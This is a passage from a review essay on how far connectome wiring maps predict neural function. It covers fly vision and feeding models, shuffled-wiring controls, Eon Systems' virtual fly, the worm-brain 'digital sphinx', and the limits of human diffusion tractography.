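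Even with the full wiring and training, the 50 models fell into three groups with different predictions for T4c. It preferred upward motion in the first group, as in the fly, downward motion in the second, and neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The task error barely distinguished the correct group from the reversed one, presumably because the decoder could learn to interpret either preference. In the reversed group, Mi4 and Mi9, both inputs to T4c, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Selecting the models with the right direction for T4c was enough to get both inputs right, so recording one cell type was enough to correct all three, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory predicts.

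The result depends on the training task. Nishiura (2025) trained the same wired network to predict its own future input, with no explicit information about motion, and T4 and T5 became only partly selective for direction.

A network can also do the task well without the fly's wiring. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the wired model with networks that specified which cell types connect but included none of the detailed wiring. One of these networks, pruned to the same number of connections as the wired model, made 2% smaller errors on film clips not used in training. So many different solutions can perform the task, and the wiring helps to select one that resembles the fly's. The team still had to combine the weights of two trained models to get the correct preferred direction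 for every subtype of T4 and T5, which was possible only because physiologists had already measured those directions.

The wired model reproduced a visual illusion that nobody had trained it on. When a moving pattern switches between light and dark from one frame to the next, flies and people see it moving backwards. Garcia-Duran and colleagues used the model to predict whether an approaching object would hit the fly. Each time the contrast switched, its estimates of position and speed went wrong, and it stopped predicting a collision.

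To test whether the approach would work for other circuits, Lappalainen and colleagues applied it to artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain with a known wiring diagram, trained a copy with the same connections on the same task, and compared the activity of individual neurons in the two. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections and the copies were trained without information about connection strengths, the median correlation was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. Giving the copies rough estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. So good measurements of synaptic strength would matter most in densely connected circuits.

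### From sugar to the proboscis

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole brain of the female fly, 127,400 neurons, without training and with a single free parameter. All the neurons obey the same equations. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires a spike when its voltage reaches −45. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neurons in proportion to the number of synapses, and the voltage then leaks back to rest.

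The model's free parameter is the size of the push from one synapse, 0.275 millivolts. Because the push fades quickly and the voltage responds slowly, the voltage rises by only about a sixth of that. By the model's equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire, or through about 83 if a second spike followed five milliseconds later. Most neurons in the model therefore need input from several active partners, or from one that fires rapidly, before they fire.

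When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, MN9 fired. After they scrambled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

They then silenced each of the 200 most active neurons in turn, reran the simulation, and counted a neuron as necessary if MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth at any of eight levels of sugar signal. Silencing had the largest effect when the signal was weak, which suggests that strong signals can reach MN9 by other routes. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the behaviour in living flies. All ten responded in the model, and eight could activate MN9. Flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, and three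 of those five were also necessary in the model.

The team applied the same procedure to water and tested the new predictions by using light to silence the neurons in flies. Five of the six types that the model classed as necessary proved necessary, as did one of the five that it classed as unnecessary.

Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure is high partly because most neuron types did not move the proboscis in the largest test, in which the team activated 106 types in the feeding region. The model was correct for 101 of them, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been correct for 92. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that produced movement, with only one false positive. In the other tests, 84% of its predictions were correct.

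Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly responding to strong sugar, and both predictions held. The model also correctly predicted a difference between two groups of touch-sensitive neurons that make similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78, onto aBN1, one of the neurons that make a fly groom its antennae. In the model, only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, an effect that can't be seen from the direct connections alone.

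A neuron called Phantom triggers the behaviour in flies but not in the model. It probably works by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits the feeding pathway. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no activity for Phantom to inhibit. Another neuron, Usnea, is important in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked the processing of neuropeptides in Usnea, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, so Usnea may act partly through neuropeptides, the kind of signal that the worm models missed.

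### Predictions for cells nobody had recorded

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung returned to the question he had debated with Movshon. He observed that wiring had explained motion vision and the heading signal only after physiologists had discovered them. He wanted to predict a function before anyone had measured it, so he chose the three types of Dm3 cell in the fly's optic lobe, whose responses nobody had reported.

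The strongest input to Dm3 comes from Tm1, a type with one cell in each column. Each Tm1 cell responds to a spot about one column wide. Seung plotted which Tm1 cells contact each Dm3 cell, and through how many synapses. If a Dm3 cell simply adds up these inputs, the plot shows the area of the visual field it responds to. The typical plot was a stripe about four times as long as wide, and the stripes of the three Dm3 types ran along the three axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to lines at a different angle, as cells in the visual cortex of mammals do.

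According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, light microscopy had already shown the oriented branches of Dm3 cells, but only the complete map revealed the network they belong to. The three types mostly inhibit one another, so Seung also predicted that a line at the wrong angle would suppress a cell's response. He acknowledged that the stripes could be longer than predicted if indirect excitatory routes are strong enough to make a cell fire.

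Further along the pathway, the connectome was not enough to determine the function of a neuron type called LC10e, which receives input through intermediate cells about lines at two different angles. LC10e could detect corners if it needs both inputs to fire, or respond to a line at either angle if one input is enough. This depends on its threshold, which the connectome does not include. Seung decided against building a network model because so many of its parameters would have been unknown.

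Others have since extended such predictions to the whole brain. According to Janelia, the research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, researchers have used the male fly's connectome to predict the visual fields of thousands of neuron types that nobody has recorded, and the predictions agree with existing physiological data.

### Do similar connections mean similar responses?

Predictions like these assume that a cell's connections largely determine what it responds to. With the mouse data, researchers can check how closely connections and responses are related in the same neurons. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) compared 148 neurons with the 4,811 neurons they contact. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, the team trained an artificial network on the recordings and used it to predict each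 neuron's response to 250 new video clips.

Neighbouring neurons tend to respond alike and also have more chances to connect, so the researchers had to control for geometry. They compared each neuron's partners with bystanders, neurons whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon without forming a synapse with it. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon formed only about one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres that it ran this close to other neurons' dendrites, so most close approaches produced no synapse.

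Neurons connected to a given neuron responded more like it than nearby unconnected neurons did. This held across layers of the cortex and between different visual areas. Connected pairs that responded more alike also had larger synapses. Similarity in what neurons responded to helped predict which ones were connected, but the location of their patches of the visual field added nothing beyond what proximity explained.

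This is good evidence that wiring and function are related in a mammal. But the relationship is a tendency across thousands of neuron pairs from a single mouse, so knowing one neuron's partners would not show what that neuron does. The result also does not show whether the wiring causes the similar activity or the reverse. Ding and colleagues cite Donald Hebb's proposal that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, in which case the similar activity could have come first.

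Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin tested connectomic predictions more directly in the fly. For *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), they recorded the visual responses of 43 cell types (the March 2025 preprint covered 91) and compared them with predictions from the connectome. Wiring predicted some properties well, including the line angle a cell responds to most strongly, which is encouraging for Seung's approach. It was surprisingly poor at predicting others, such as the size of the area of the visual field that a cell responds to.

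*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) reports that wiring also predicted preferences for direction and colour. The failed prediction of patch size was based on how widely a cell's branches spread. Seung's method might avoid this problem because he used the actual contacts between cells, and a Dm3 cell's branches cover many more columns than the three or so that supply its strong input.

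They also found that adding up the activity of a cell's inputs in proportion to their synapses, as steps 3 and 4 of the recipe usually do, did not describe the cell's response well. Strong inputs tended to resemble one another and had more influence than their share of the synapses would suggest. A model that gives ten synapses exactly twice the effect of five may therefore underestimate the strongest connections.

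Cell types with similar connections also did not necessarily respond alike, although types that responded alike tended to have similar connections. Suppose that 40 of 100 pairs of cell types have similar wiring, and that the ten pairs that respond alike are all among those 40. Every pair that responds alike then has similar wiring, but only a quarter of the pairs with similar wiring respond alike. The preprint concluded that physiology predicts wiring better than wiring predicts physiology. The published abstract drops that sentence and says instead that a particular subset of connections best describes how cell types differ in function.

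Clandinin told The Transmitter that models based on a connectome alone may give a "sketch" of what a brain area does, but aren't useful at finer resolution. He compared them to a pointillist painting, in which you can't learn much about the scene from a single dot. The motion model fits this comparison, since its predictions were better for the set of 50 than for any one of them.

### How much researchers already knew

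| Function | What was known before the prediction | How the prediction did |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for light or dark | Known for 32 cell types | All 32 right; 33 other predictions |
| Motion detection by T4 and T5 | Cells, directions and much of the mechanism | Right for the best group of models |
| Starting to feed on sugar | Sensory cells, motor neuron and ten types in between | Mostly right |
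| Effect of Ir94e on feeding | Nothing direct; earlier work pointed to attraction | Right |
| Antennal grooming | The main cell types | Found them, and a new difference between two sensory groups |
| Preferred angle of Dm3 cells | Shape only | Prediction published before any recordings |

The table supports John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, who told The Transmitter that most published models had predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained. Physiologists and geneticists had worked out motion detection before anyone had mapped the wiring, as the review *Connectomes* recounts. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* had also already traced the feeding circuit from sensory to motor neurons, a path of only three or four synapses. This short path favours a model with identical neurons and one free parameter, because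 errors have few steps in which to build up.

The models also relied directly on earlier knowledge. Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs on motion because physiologists had shown that this circuit detects it. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, so they knew where to put the signal in and where to read it out. A researcher with a complete map of a brain region whose function is unknown would have no task to train a model on and no obvious place to look for the output.

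Benjamin Cowley, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worked in the opposite direction, modelling part of the fly visual system before the fly connectome existed. He knocked out groups of neurons in courting males and fitted the model to the resulting changes in their behaviour. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions. But he warned that staying closer to the connectome makes it harder to train a model to match behaviour and recordings.

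The motion model also made predictions that no earlier experiment could have suggested, including that a cell type called TmY3 might respond to moving bright edges even though it receives no input from known motion detectors. This would mean that the fly has a second motion pathway alongside T4 and T5. The prediction cannot come from TmY3's asymmetric connections alone, because 19 cell types have such inputs and the models classed only 12 as tuned to direction. Recording from TmY3 would test the combination of wiring and task on a cell whose response nobody knew in advance.

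## Testing models of real wiring against shuffled wiring

A model built from a connectome may predict activity correctly mainly because of its number of neurons, its balance between excitation and inhibition, or its training, rather than its exact connections. Modellers test this by scrambling the connections and running the model again. If the scrambled network predicts activity just as well, the exact wiring did not explain the success. When Shiu and colleagues scrambled the connection strengths in their feeding model, the motor neuron MN9 almost never fired.

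If the shuffled network does worse, something that the shuffling destroyed must have mattered, but it could be a coarse feature that many other wirings share.

### What a shuffle keeps

Many shuffles swap neurons' partners. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the modeller connects A to D and C to B instead, then repeats this for many randomly chosen pairs of connections. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but with different partners.

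In two copies of the two-neuron memory with *w* = 2, neurons 1 and 2 inhibit each other and store one bit, and neurons 3 and 4 do the same with another. If a swap replaces 1→2 and 3→4 with 1→4 and 3→2, the four neurons form a single loop, in which 1 inhibits 4, 4 inhibits 3, 3 inhibits 2, and 2 inhibits 1. The loop settles with either 1 and 3 firing or 2 and 4 firing, so it stores only one bit.

There are nine ways to wire four neurons so that each has one input and one output and none connects to itself. Three of these wirings form two pairs, and the other six form a loop of four. All nine can store at least one bit, so anyone who tested only for one bit would find that the connection counts were enough. Only the three paired wirings can store two bits. A cruder shuffle that kept only the total of four connections could produce a network with no loop (1→2, 1→3, 1→4 and 2→3, for example),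 which stores nothing. Compared with that network, the real wiring would seem essential even for one bit.

Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, arranged such controls from the loosest to the strictest:

| Control | What it keeps | What follows if the real wiring still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Number of neurons, density of connections, overall strength | The wiring is not random |
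| Matched for counts and weights | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, and its total outgoing weight | It matters which neurons connect to which |
| Matched for cell class | Also the number of connections from each class of cell to each other class | It matters which individual cells connect, even within a class |

Loosely matched controls can make the real wiring look better than it is. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues to judge which way an edge was moving. In the first comparison, the real network and a random one both started from parameters already trained on the task with the real wiring. After five training steps, the real network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698. When both started from the same untrained parameters, the gap disappeared. The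 real network was still slightly less active, but this advantage also disappeared when Dhiman used a control network matched for connection counts.

This doesn't show that the fly's wiring is useless for learning. Dhiman stopped after ten training steps, while the original model was trained for about 250,000. The matched networks were also only lightly shuffled, with at least two thirds of the connections left in place.

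Shuffling often changes both which neurons or regions connect and how strong each connection is. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) separates these effects for human connectomes used as fixed networks. Shuffling the strengths while keeping every connection in place accounted for 40% to 79% of the adult connectomes' apparent advantage, depending on the type of shuffle. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tests whether real wiring is a better starting point for simulated evolution than random wiring, and the outcome depends on what the shuffle preserves where signals enter and leave the network.

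### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked around a virtual world, stopped to groom itself and ate. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest, and describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

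1. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
2. The whole-brain model of Shiu and colleagues computes how the rest of the brain responds.
3. Software reads off the activity of a few chosen neurons. One called oDN1 sets the walking speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. A simulated body carries out these commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

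The body comes with controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly, and these controllers, rather than the brain model, coordinate the leg movements. In a living fly, the nerve cord does much of this, but the model has no nerve cord.

Eon acknowledged most of the limits itself. It called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity should affect the movements, and they used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Hunger, learning and hormones were largely missing. The company also warned against taking the result as proof that structure alone could produce the fly's whole range of behaviour. It compared its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison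 is fair, but it also implies that the simulated body would move like a fly whatever was controlling it.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, makes roughly this objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body that can already walk and groom will make almost any input look like behaviour, even the output of a random generator, and that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the fly vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, and said the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

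Eon's account does not mention testing a scrambled brain in the same body, which is the obvious check. The legs would presumably step the same way, because the controllers move them. But the wiring may affect when the fly eats, because Eon triggers feeding from MN9, which scrambling almost always silenced.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted a more striking control in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body and fed randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's legs and body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

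They trained only this output network, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Here the reward was for matching the joint movements of real flies. The worm's connections stayed fixed, and the sphinx learned to walk very realistically.

Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues called the model of a worm brain controlling a fly body "biologically meaningless" and concluded that lifelike behaviour is not evidence of a lifelike brain. When a flexible trained network connects the brain to the body, training can make up for almost anything wrong with the brain.

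The sphinx therefore gives reason to doubt that a convincing video means a faithful simulation. It is a much weaker objection to models that make predictions about particular neurons. The feeding model agreed with experiments in which Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in living flies. Nobody had trained it to match those experiments, so a flexible output network could not have produced the agreement. The sphinx also does not show that fly walking is unrelated to fly wiring. A released simulation of the fly's nerve cord produces a walking rhythm from a circuit of 148 neurons, three of which are interneurons that link the circuit's inputs to its motor neurons. When Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, removed any one of these three, the rhythm failed, so the rhythm in that model depends on particular neurons.

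*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* on 17 August 2026 with an assessment that called the evidence for its basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. Although the paper is about controls, Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain but didn't test one, and a reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. The paper partly addresses this by attributing the cycles in the worm's neurons to regular sensory signals from the stepping legs. It is unknown whether a worm's brain would do as well at a task without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight.

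A third reviewer asked how the team would have known the model was useless if they had put a fly's brain in it. They could have found the problem only by comparing the model with other wirings or with recordings from real neurons, because nothing about the walking would have shown it.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to control a simulated fly body, one of them with the connections of the female fly's whole brain. During the fastest turns, the fly's direction with that network was off by an average of 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a version matched for connection counts, 13.9 for an ordinary artificial network and 125 for a random network.

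The model fly with shuffled wiring could still walk and turn, but the real wiring made it more accurate. It is hard to say what this means for living flies, because Jin and colleagues treated glutamate and histamine as excitatory, whereas modellers of the fly usually treat both as inhibitory. If the real wiring did better even with many connections wrongly set as excitatory, the advantage probably came from which neurons connect rather than from the computation the fly performs with them.

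### How much activity, and where it goes

Therianos asked what the larval fly's wiring does before any training. The model included the 2,825 neurons that can all reach one another through the wiring. Each neuron added up its inputs and responded with the same saturating curve, and Therianos fitted no parameters to individual neurons. The real network and 1,000 matched networks therefore differed only in their wiring.

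The real and matched networks were nearly the same on two broad measures, gain and dimensionality. Therianos measured gain as the largest amplification possible in one step divided by the long-run amplification. It was 1.325 for the real wiring, 1.309 on average for the networks matched for counts and weights, and 2.079 for a random network. The agreement on gain is partly automatic, because the matched networks keep each neuron's total outgoing weight. That objection does not apply to dimensionality, the number of independent patterns of activity that the network can preserve. Dimensionality was 2,426 for the real wiring, less than 1% different in the matched networks, and only 1,503 in the random one. The real wiring preserved more dimensions than the matched networks when only a few independent signals came in. With eight signals, it preserved 8.5 and they preserved 6.2.

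The bigger difference was in where activity went when input was sparse. Therianos fed random signals in through a small set of entry points and counted the neurons that became active:

| Wiring | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Random | 100% |
| Matched for counts and weights | 66.8% |
| Matched for cell class as well | 39.2% |
| Real | 19.9% |

With the real wiring, activity stayed within a fifth of the neurons, and none of the 1,000 networks in either matched set came close to that. The share of active neurons was 80 percentage points higher in the random network than in the real one. Connection counts and weights account for about 33 of those points, cell classes for 28, and the exact choice of partners for 19.

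The exact choice of partners made the biggest difference in the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. When partners were shuffled but still came from the right cell classes, 95% of its Kenyon cells became active, compared with 6.5% under the real wiring. Under the real wiring, activity spread mainly to neurons in the smell pathway and did not reach the central complex, which the fly uses for navigation.

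Therianos withdrew two other claims after stricter checks. One was that the exact wiring into the mushroom body helps it represent smells in more dimensions. The best of three runs with the real wiring scored 1.535, and the best of the 30 shuffled networks scored 1.522. But the three runs averaged 1.420, well within the range of the shuffled networks, which averaged 1.367.

The confinement result held under different thresholds for counting a neuron as active and different assignments of excitatory and inhibitory signs. One weakness is that the matched networks keep the total weight each neuron sends out but not the total it receives. Restoring the incoming totals recovered about 37% of the confinement, although different neurons were active. The model also has no spikes or neuromodulators, and nobody has measured whether activity in a living larva stays within the same fifth of the brain.

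### Tuning the unmeasured quantities

Therianos could avoid tuning because the aim was not to reproduce any behaviour. A model that has to perform a task needs values for everything the connectome leaves out. Liu compared three ways of choosing them:

1. *Shared tuning.* Adjust the unmeasured quantities until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled networks.
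2. *Separate tuning.* Find the best values for each wiring.
3. *Constrained tuning.* Find the best values for each wiring among those that independent measurements allow.

Suppose the two neurons that inhibit each other make eight contacts in each direction. As before, they can store a bit if the gain is above 1.25. A shuffled version with six contacts needs a gain above 1.67. If a modeller raises the gain only until the real pair works, say to 1.3, the shuffled pair will fail at that gain. If the modeller tunes the gain separately for each pair, both work. If recordings put the gain between 1.4 and 1.6, only the real pair would work, and its advantage would be genuine. If they put it below 1.2, neither pair would store anything, and the comparison would show only that the model lacked something.

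Tuning a model to work with the real wiring, then using the same settings for shuffled wiring, favours the real wiring even when the wiring makes no difference. Liu demonstrated this by labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others from the same kind of shuffle. On average, the labelled network did better for all six kinds of shuffle, by between 0.015 and 0.18. This happens because some of the settings that work for the chosen network do so only by chance, and that advantage doesn't carry over to the other networks.

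The fly vision model gives a clearer case. Liu rotated all its connection patterns by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do the task almost as well as the original (an error of about 5.36, compared with 5.25) because it performs the same computation on a rotated image. But with the parameters and decoder trained on the original wiring, its error was 7.01, worse than that of a network with spatially scrambled connections (5.74) or of always reporting no motion (5.77). Another 20,000 training steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated network still did worse than the scrambled one.

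Liu then applied the three methods to claims about other parts of the fly's brain. One model of the mushroom body learned to associate 60 smells with reward or punishment, and Liu scored how much it retained. In the fly, one family of dopamine neurons signals reward and another signals punishment, and the two reach different output neurons. Mixing up the connections of the two families lowered the score by 0.22 with shared or constrained tuning and by 0.40 with separate tuning. The mixed-up wiring did not score higher in any of the 200 settings. The claim that separate dopamine signals improve learning therefore seems to hold, at least in this model.

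Liu simulated 155 neurons of the fly's compass, the ring of neurons that carries its heading signal as a patch of activity, with 400 combinations of unmeasured values. The real wiring kept the patch going in the dark in 42% of the combinations, and thoroughly rewired versions never did. When only one set of connections was shuffled, the patch survived in 10% or 5% of the combinations, depending on the set. However, Liu mentions another study in which training a separate gain for every neuron allowed shuffled compass wiring to hold a heading, though not on a ring.

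A claim about the outputs of the Kenyon cells did not hold up, because the result depended on how the model was tuned. Liu shuffled the output connections across the cells' several subtypes. The real wiring outperformed the shuffled version by 0.09 with shared tuning and with separate tuning, but did worse by 0.09 with constrained tuning.

The result depends on one subtype, α′β′, which makes up 17.7% of the Kenyon cells. These cells are especially excitable, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. But the model with the real wiring learns best when their share of the active cells is low, and tuning it until it learned tended to produce unrealistically low values.

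Imaging suggests the share is actually about 44%. Near that value, the model with the real wiring learned in only one of 120 settings, while the shuffled versions learned in about a third. Liu attributes this failure to the model rather than the fly's wiring, which is reasonable since real flies do learn smells. The comparison can't show which wiring is better for learning until someone builds a model that learns at the measured share.

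### Different models from the same wiring

Separate training runs can produce different models even when the wiring and task are the same. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined the 50 fly vision models that Lappalainen and colleagues had trained with identical connections. Each model has eight subtypes of motion detector, which makes 400 preferred directions in all. Only 190 of these were within 45 degrees of the direction in real flies, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. The ten models that did the task best, which supplied many of the published predictions, were within 45 degrees for 51 of their 80 directions.

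The models also differed in how they worked. Dhawan silenced the outputs of the motion detectors T4 and T5 and tested the models on eight clips. Of the 50 models, 40 judged at most two clips correctly, but two still judged at least six correctly. Dhawan also searched for a small group of cell types that could keep T4 and T5 tuned to direction on its own, and found one in half of the models. Dhawan detected no link between how well a model did the task and whether it had such a group. An explanation based on a single trained model may therefore reflect chance differences in training.

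Dhawan also trained ordinary artificial networks, without any fly wiring, on the same film clips. At certain speeds, these networks also registered a pattern of switching contrast as moving backwards, the illusion that Garcia-Duran and colleagues had found in the wired model. Neither kind of network reproduced another illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of gradual shading. The comparison shows that a fly-like illusion can appear without a fly's connections, but it does not isolate the effect of the wiring, because the ordinary networks also differ from the fly models in architecture and training.

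### Which properties need the exact wiring

| Property of the model | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Overall gain and dimensionality (larva) | Almost entirely connection counts and weights |
| Spread of sparse input (larva) | Counts and weights, cell classes and exact partners, in roughly similar shares |
| Better learning with separate dopamine signals | Which family of dopamine neurons reaches which output neurons |
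| Persistent heading signal | Exact wiring, with suitable gains |
| Advantage of the Kenyon cells' output wiring | Unsettled, because the model fails at measured values |
| Realistic walking in Eon's fly and the sphinx | Controllers or output networks trained to imitate flies |
| Backwards-motion illusion | Not fly wiring, since ordinary trained networks show it |

A property that survives shuffling can still belong to the whole network. The larva's gain and dimensionality come from the connections taken together, and no single neuron has either, even though many other arrangements would give nearly the same values. Such a property nearly meets Wimsatt's condition of intersubstitution, but that alone doesn't make it a sum over the neurons.

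In this model of the fly's compass, rearranging the connections destroys the heading signal. But the real wiring also lost the signal in 58% of the settings Liu tried, mostly because excitation and inhibition were out of balance. The exact wiring is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the compass here.

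## Connections between regions of the human brain

Most of the shuffling tests needed a map of single synapses, which nobody has for a human brain. Researchers who study people have to work with estimates of the fibre bundles between brain regions. In *The emergent properties of the connected brain*, Thiebaut de Schotten and Forkel (2022) make a strong case for the importance of this coarser wiring. They argue that behaviour and thought emerge when regions of the cortex interact, and that the connections between regions do more than pass signals along.

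In CNRS News' *In the brain, connections rule the roost!* (2022), Thiebaut de Schotten argues against the idea that each mental function has its own place in the brain. He traces the idea to phrenology, whose followers judged people's character by the bumps on their skulls. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca gave it better support by linking speech production to an area at the front of the brain. Thiebaut de Schotten objects that many different tasks can activate the same region. He compares connections to the conductor of an orchestra because he thinks they turn signals up or down and temporarily bring regions into contact.

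Experiments on ferrets published in 2000 show that what a brain region does depends heavily on its input. Researchers rerouted the nerve fibres that carry signals from the eye so that they fed areas that normally process sound. Those areas developed an arrangement of cells like that of the visual cortex, and the animals could use them to see. This doesn't show that any region could do any job, because the visual and auditory areas are both sensory cortex and already have a lot in common.

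Thiebaut de Schotten and Forkel credit connections with more influence than the traditional view does, although the word "emergent" in their title might suggest an argument against wiring maps. A function that needs two regions and the bundle between them is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, because neither region has it alone. Someone with a good enough map might still be able to infer that function from it.

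Thiebaut de Schotten and Forkel write that connections "determine the brain's functional organization", a stronger claim than the evidence from smaller nervous systems supports. Whether a bundle of axons strengthens or weakens a signal depends on the synapses at its far end and on the gain of the neurons there, and a map of bundles includes neither.

### Inferring bundles from the movement of water

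Diffusion MRI shows the bundles only indirectly, by measuring how water moves. According to Le Bihan (2026), in *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain*, an unobstructed water molecule drifts 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre in a twentieth of a second. That is about the size of a cell, so membranes and the fatty sheaths around axons get in its way, and the direction in which water moves most easily at each point is probably that of the fibres.

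Tractography software turns these directions into bundles. It starts at one point, takes a small step in the local direction, and repeats this from each new point until it reaches the cortex. Each path is a streamline, and researchers usually take the number of streamlines between two regions as the strength of their connection.

Tractography goes wrong where bundles meet. If one bundle runs from P to Q and another from R to S, and they lie side by side for a short stretch, the scan shows a single direction there. A streamline that comes in from P could then plausibly leave at Q or at S. Two bundles allow four routes, two of them false, and six bundles allow 36 routes, 30 of them false.

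Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, tested how accurately tractography reconstructs known bundles of nerve fibers. A radiologist picked out 25 large bundles from one person's brain, which together fill 71% of its white matter. The team then simulated the scan that a brain with only those bundles would produce. Twenty research groups submitted 96 reconstructions based on the simulated scan.

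On average, a reconstruction contained 21 of the 25 real bundles, but only about a third of their volume. It also contained 88 bundles that did not exist. Many of the errors were systematic, and 41 false bundles appeared in most of the reconstructions. More than 80% of them included a bundle resembling the arcuate fasciculus, which exists in real brains but which the team had not put into the simulated one.

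Sharper images would not fix tractography's errors. When Maier-Hein and colleagues gave the software the exact fibre direction at every point in a simulated brain, it recovered about three quarters of the bundles' volume but still produced about 100 false bundles. They caution that error rates may differ in studies of real brains. They also had to use tractography to build the simulated brain, which may have favoured some of the methods they tested.

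In animals, anatomists can check diffusion MRI tractography without relying on simulation by injecting a tracer that travels along axons and seeing where it ends up. *Comparison between diffusion MRI tractography and histological tract-tracing of cortico-cortical structural connectivity* (2019) reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.91 between the two methods in ferrets.

*Microscopy-informed structural connectivity mapping in the in vivo human brain* (Zhu, Dinsdale and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in macaques, standard tractography ranks a connected pair of regions above an unconnected pair about 91% of the time, but its estimates of connection strength correlate with tracer results at only about 0.6. Zhu and colleagues also trained a neural network on microscope images of macaque fibres to improve the estimated fibre directions. This reduced false positives but left the ranking accuracy and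 the correlation about the same.

*Mesoscale Brain Mapping* describes a contest in which teams tuned their tractography software on one tracer injection in a macaque and then applied it to another. The software often failed where fibres branch, fan out or turn. *Bridging Histology and Tractography* (2026) reports that tractography misses some connections in the human prefrontal cortex and produces other, implausible ones. Tractography therefore seems good enough to rank pairs of regions by how strongly they connect, but it is weak evidence that any particular bundle exists.

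### From bundles to correlated activity

In *Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity*, Honey, Sporns and colleagues (2009) asked how well a map of the brain's nerve fibre bundles predicts activity in the same people. They mapped the bundles of five volunteers and recorded their resting brain activity with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They divided the cortex into 998 patches of about 1.5 square centimetres each.

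Averaged over the five people, structural and functional connectivity had a correlation of 0.36, which rose to 0.66 when the team merged the patches into 66 larger regions. The wiring therefore accounted for 13% of the variation in functional connectivity between patches and 44% between the larger regions. Averaging over larger regions also removes noise and blurs differences in how individual brains fold, so the rise doesn't mean that wiring matters more between them.

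Inferring wiring from activity is much less reliable than inferring activity from wiring. To detect 80% of the structural connections, Honey and colleagues had to use a cut-off that also included more than 40% of the unconnected pairs. Because there were about 30 unconnected pairs for every connected one, only about 6% of the connections detected this way would be real. Even in a simulated network, where the connections were known exactly, the share was only 28%.

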